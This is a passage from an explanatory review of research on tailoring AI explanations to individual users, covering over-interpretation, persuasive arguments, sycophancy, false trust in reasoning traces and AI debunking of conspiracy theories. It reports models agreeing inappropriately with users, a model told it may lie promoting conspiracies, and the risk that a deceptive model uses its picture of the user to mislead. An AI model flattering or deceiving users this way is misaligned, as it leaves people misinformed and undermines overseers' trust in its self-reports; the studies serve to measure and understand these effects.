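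Kim and colleagues give hypothetical examples. In one, a model that has processed a software project's whole history talks to the project's developers, identifies what they have missed, and suggests what to try next. In another, a conversational version of the chess program AlphaZero finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower, positional play. It then designs puzzles to teach her an idea that no human player has discovered. Kim and colleagues consider this the main promise of the approach, because people could otherwise fall further behind the systems they use.

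The chess example is also the easiest to check, because a player can test whether the new idea wins games, regardless of why AlphaZero used it. An applicant rejected by a model has no similar way to test the model's explanation of the decision.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on a cooperative model, and that a deceptive one could use its picture of the user to mislead her. They add that even an honest conversation may miss important behaviour, because it follows the user's interests instead of covering the whole model. They therefore recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work, such as looking for hidden goals. They also note that a model's picture of its user may change its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

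Testing the approach would be difficult too. The user's replies are part of the method, so two people who start with the same question may get different explanations, and researchers can't easily tell whether the model or the person caused the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest partly replacing human participants with language models, while still measuring practical results such as how quickly someone fixes a faulty model. KnowSim matched real users unevenly, so such a substitute would need checking for each kind of user. Conversations also leave no fixed explanation for others to examine, so Kim and colleagues propose that the model write a summary at the end. An auditor could read that summary, but it would be another of the model's own accounts of itself.

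They do suggest one way to test a model's account, which they compare to brain surgery on a patient who is awake and talking. Researchers would change something inside the model, ask it to explain the effect, and look for contradictions. Suppose a model tells an applicant that it refused her because of her debts and that her postcode played no part. The bank could resubmit the application with lower debts, and again with only the postcode changed. Researchers could also suppress the parts of the model that respond to postcodes. If the model still refused her with lower debts but accepted her after either of the other changes, its explanation would be false, even if it had worked out exactly what she knew and used words she understood.

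## When does fitting an explanation to a person mislead them?

A language model's explanation of its own decision can suit the reader and still be false. An explanation can also mislead when every statement in it is true, because people draw conclusions that it doesn't support.

### Filling in what the explanation leaves out

Tailoring usually means leaving things out, and readers may not notice what is missing. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this on 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw explanations of a model that predicted whether someone was at high risk of a chronic disease. The researchers used only simple models, so they could guarantee that the explanations were accurate.

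Each participant saw four types of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation showed whether the first statement was true, but not whether the second was. For example, a chart of how much the model relies on each input overall doesn't show whether a higher insulin level raises or lowers the predicted risk.

| Explanation | Right about what it stated | What it left unstated |
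|---|---|---|
| Map of how the prediction changes with two inputs | 85% | Whether those two inputs matter most |
| Chart of each input's overall importance | 68% | How an input affected this person's result |
| Counterfactual (the smallest change that would reverse the result) | 53% | Whether the inputs it mentions matter most |
| The model itself, as a formula or a decision tree | 50% | The combined effect of several inputs |

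People did much worse on the second kind of statement. Their best result was 39%, for counterfactuals, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. They over-interpreted the map and the importance chart the most, the two explanations they found easiest to understand. For the importance chart and the full model, people who read too much into the explanation were significantly more confident than those who recognised its limits.

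The scoring may explain part of the contrast between easy and hard explanations. Someone confused by a counterfactual might choose "cannot infer" and get a point for it, although Xuan and colleagues found that unconfident people chose that answer only slightly more often than average. Understanding an explanation also doesn't seem to be harmful in itself, since participants who did well on questions about what the explanation stated did about as well as everyone else on questions about what it left unstated.

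The mistakes were also reasonable. The researchers had picked the two inputs on the map at random from those the model used. A person drawing such a map would normally pick the inputs that mattered most, and Harding and colleagues' theory predicts that listeners will assume the inputs were chosen this way. None of these explanations was personalised, but tailored explanations are also selective. If a bank mentions an applicant's debts because she asked about them, it should tell her that this is the reason, or she may conclude that they mattered most.

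### Arguments that suit the buyer

A system can also select true statements in order to persuade. Carenini and Moore (2001), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of User Tailoring*, built a program that wrote short arguments in favour of houses. It first asked each buyer how much she cared about features such as location and quality, and how much she liked each option, such as a Victorian or a modern style. It then estimated how much she would value a house:

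value = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Each *v* is how much the buyer likes one feature of the house, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the weight she gives that feature, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose a house scores 0.6 for location and 0.9 for quality. A buyer who gives location 70% of the weight and quality 30% would value the house at 0.69, and one who gives location 30% and quality 70% would value it at 0.81. The program would start with location for the first buyer and quality for the second, and for each buyer it would omit any feature that mattered too little to her.

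In the experiment, 30 people each listed their four favourite houses from a set. The program then presented a new house that it had designed to suit that person. Ten people saw only the details of the house. Another ten also read an argument tailored to them, and the last ten read one written for an average buyer who cared equally about everything. People who read the tailored argument rated the new house 0.88 standard deviations above the average for the houses on their list. The other two groups rated it 0.25 to 0.33 standard deviations above average, and both differences from the tailored group were statistically significant.

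Tintarev and Masthoff describe this result as a greater likelihood of adopting the house, but the significant result was for how much people liked it, which Carenini and Moore treated as a more precise measure of the same thing. Neither measure shows that anyone chose better, because nobody lived in the house afterwards. The buyers may well have been right to like a house that the program had designed for them. But a seller could use the same method to promote an unsuitable house by mentioning only the few things about it that the buyer would like.

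The tailored argument may also have discouraged people from looking further. Those who read it spent an average of 2 minutes 44 seconds exploring other houses afterwards, compared with 3 minutes 56 seconds for people who read no argument. Exploring less saves time if the new house is a good choice, but it makes a buyer who has been misled less likely to discover the mistake.

### Agreeing with the user

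A system that knows what someone believes can tell her that she is right. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Agreement is often appropriate, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted only cases in which a model endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The study used 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with a particular invented user. Fourteen models answered the messages with and without extra information about that user, and another language model judged the answers. In one check, its verdicts matched the majority verdict of human judges in 92% of cases.

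| Information added before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with the user | +3.53 |
| Profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| Long technical conversation alone | −1.45 |

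The profile raised the models' rate of agreement from about 22% to 29%, by a rough calculation from the published averages. Every model agreed more when it had the profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A company could therefore avoid most of the problem by choosing its model carefully. The users were invented and the messages were meant to provoke agreement, so the study doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. All 14 models are older than the strongest ones now available.

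*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 students at American colleges who used a chatbot for two weeks, sending it 90 queries each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without a profile based on each student's conversations. They counted advice as agreeing with the person asking if it failed to point out that the person had done anything wrong. The profiles increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout and GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, though Llama's agreement increased by 25% when it had the conversations themselves.

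The students also rated political explanations by two of the models. When a model had correctly inferred a student's politics, its explanations reflected her views more closely, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. Even if such an explanation contains nothing false, it may poorly inform a student who wants to know what the other side thinks.

Rewarding a model for a pleasant manner can also make it agree with users when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using automated graders that rewarded values such as supportiveness and empathy. For "social harmony", for instance, the researchers instructed the grader to reward avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The trained model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the graders discouraged the same values. The researchers had picked values likely to cause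 trouble; values picked at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

The danger is clearest with the bank applicant who is wrongly sure that an old late payment caused her refusal. If the bank's assistant tailors its explanation by agreeing with her, it confirms the belief it most needed to correct.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Some explanations mislead because they look like good reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to eight hard problems in maths, physics and chemistry. The model got four right. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, and few knew enough to solve the problems themselves.

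The researchers split the 125 participants evenly into five groups. One group saw only the model's answers. Each of the others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A second model wrote the arguments afterwards. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

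| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures only partly support this. People who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but no more wrong ones. False trust was highest with no explanation. One-sided arguments increased acceptance of wrong answers by only about four points, while arguments for and against reduced it by seven. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even the seven-point difference could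 be due to chance.

The evidence that people misjudge explanations is stronger. In 83% of cases, participants said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written the argument after the answer was given. They said the same of the real traces in 56.5% of cases. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

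Before seeing each answer, participants also said how well they knew the problem. The next table shows the rate of false trust for each level of familiarity.

| What participants saw | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it given time" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 29.2% | 51.0% | 54.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 33.3% | 41.3% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 21.4% | 44.9% | 48.1% |
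| Argument for the answer | 33.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 28.6% | 35.7% | 45.9% |

People who knew the answer did best with no explanation or a summary, judging about 80% of answers correctly. Those who thought they might solve the problem did best with arguments for and against, judging 64.0% correctly, compared with 47.4% for the answer alone. Among people who couldn't solve it, traces did slightly better than arguments for and against, and one-sided arguments barely reduced false trust. This pattern may favour matching the type of explanation to the reader's knowledge, but it needs testing on more people because some percentages in the first column could rest on as few as 13 judgements.

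These explanations were not tailored to anyone, but people may feel that a chatbot's answers are tailored to them. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was wildly wrong. Sundar suggests that a reply to a person's exact question "seems very tailored".

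### Starting from a false belief to correct it

An explainer who knows what someone believes can also use relevant evidence to change her mind. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over several turns. People's belief in their theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's checked claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

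The journal later issued an expression of concern about the study because the researchers had found inconsistencies in its data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Costello and colleagues published corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, but the main result is still about 20%.

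*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) removed one feature of the conversations at a time to test whether they worked because they were personal or because they contained good evidence. Its two experiments had 1,290 and 903 participants, who all rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

| Version | Experiment | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | First | 10.9 points |
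| AI informs but doesn't try to persuade | First | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | First | 13.8 |
| AI's aim to persuade disclosed | First | 9.1 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | First | 11.9 |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoned arguments | First | 3.8 |
| Standard conversation | Second | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | Second | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | Second | 1.4 |

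Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. A single message still produced an estimated 79% of it, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on a back-and-forth. The first experiment could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so it may have missed smaller differences between versions. Most people kept their belief in some form. In the second experiment, 23.1% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory leaned against it after the standard conversation.

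However, every version was tailored. Even the single message responded to the participant's own theory and reasons. The experiments therefore show that evidence was necessary, but not whether a well-written factual article about the same theory would have worked as well. To test that, researchers could give some believers a rebuttal written for someone who believes the same theory for different reasons, much as the bank would need to send some applicants the wrong letter.

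Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, come closer to separating two kinds of tailoring in a study of 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. One conversation was tailored to the information behind a participant's belief and another to the participant's values. Both reduced belief more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. The two did not differ significantly, so appealing to values added no detectable benefit, but both versions addressed the participant's specific claim.

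Facts may not be the only reason AI conversations change beliefs, either. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that the conversations also reduced belief in conspiracy theories soon after major events, including the first assassination attempt on Donald Trump, when little evidence was available. The AI then relied more on advising people to consult credible sources and admit what they didn't know. People may not retain such advice, though. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) found that correcting particular beliefs did not make people better at telling true claims from false ones on their own.

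### Choosing truths and changing claims

Whether tailoring helps or harms people depends partly on whether the explainer selects which truths to tell them or changes the claims themselves. In the wet-floor example, Mary's two housemates hear different facts, but if they compare the two accounts, they will find that both are true and fit together. A chatbot would fail this test if it told one applicant that late payments count and another that they don't, depending on what each already thinks.

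In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. The same instruction would still let a bank's assistant choose which facts to give an applicant.

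But a rule against false statements doesn't prevent every false belief. Suppose an applicant fails both of the bank's tests but has asked only about her debts, so the letter mentions only those. She may infer that her payment record was fine, pay off the debts and get refused again. The letter would pass the test of comparing notes, because it doesn't contradict another letter that mentions missed payments.

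Evaluative words cause a different problem. Carenini and Moore's program described the quality of one house as "good" to one buyer and "excellent" to another. This was deliberate, because the second buyer loved Victorian houses and the first was less keen. Both descriptions are correct if "excellent" means "excellent for you", but if the buyers take the words as a verdict on the building, the program has told them different things about the same house. The program could avoid the ambiguity by writing that the house is Victorian, a style the buyer said she likes.

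The political explanations in Jain and colleagues' study are harder to classify. Two accounts of a tax cut could contain only true statements, even if one presents it mainly as relief for families and the other as a loss to public services. Comparing them would show a difference in emphasis but no contradiction. A stricter test would be to ask readers what they now believe about the facts their account left out. Xuan and colleagues' method does this, and the bank could use it by asking applicants whether they can conclude anything about their payment record from the letter.

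### Private guesses and unequal accounts

A system that tailors explanations to someone's traits has to guess those traits or ask about them. In Jain and colleagues' study, students judged that Claude Sonnet 4 had an at least somewhat accurate idea of their politics in 45% of cases, and GPT 4.1 Mini in 71%. When the guess is wrong, the explanation may be tailored to views the person doesn't hold. Correct guesses can also be unwelcome. Jain and colleagues cite research by Jones and colleagues in which many people found language models trained on their social media posts creepy or invasive. They also cite evidence that models can infer personality from a conversation of just 15 turns, so a customer who asks for help may reveal more than she intends.

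A bank that stores guesses about its applicants' education, anxiety or politics must protect those guesses from leaks and keep them out of its lending decisions. It doesn't need them to correct a mistake that an applicant has just made in a message. This is a good reason to tailor explanations to people's questions and mistakes rather than to their personalities.

Tailoring can also widen the gap between readers, as Schneider and Handali feared. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, more educated people understood the explanations better, scoring about a third of a point higher out of eight for each level of education. The explanations people found easiest were also the ones they over-interpreted most. A bank that sent simple charts to less educated applicants might therefore give the most misleading format to the people most likely to misread it. Language models may also treat stubborn users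 worse. When given no user profile, the models Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it.

Explanations of similar decisions are also hard to compare when they are tailored to different people. Suppose a bank refuses to lend to two neighbours who have the same debts. One neighbour's letter discusses her debts and the other's discusses his low income, because the bank's system predicts that each will find that reason easier to accept. Both letters could be true, since the bank measures debts as a share of income. But the neighbours can't tell whether the bank applied the same rule to both of them, and a regulator looking for discrimination would have to separate differences in treatment from differences in wording.

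The bank could state the same rule in every letter, along with every reason that counted against the applicant, and tailor only what it adds to this. One neighbour might need to know how the bank calculates the ratio, while the other might need to know that an old late payment didn't affect the decision. The letters would be slightly longer than fully tailored ones, but the neighbours could compare them and see that the bank had used the same limit.
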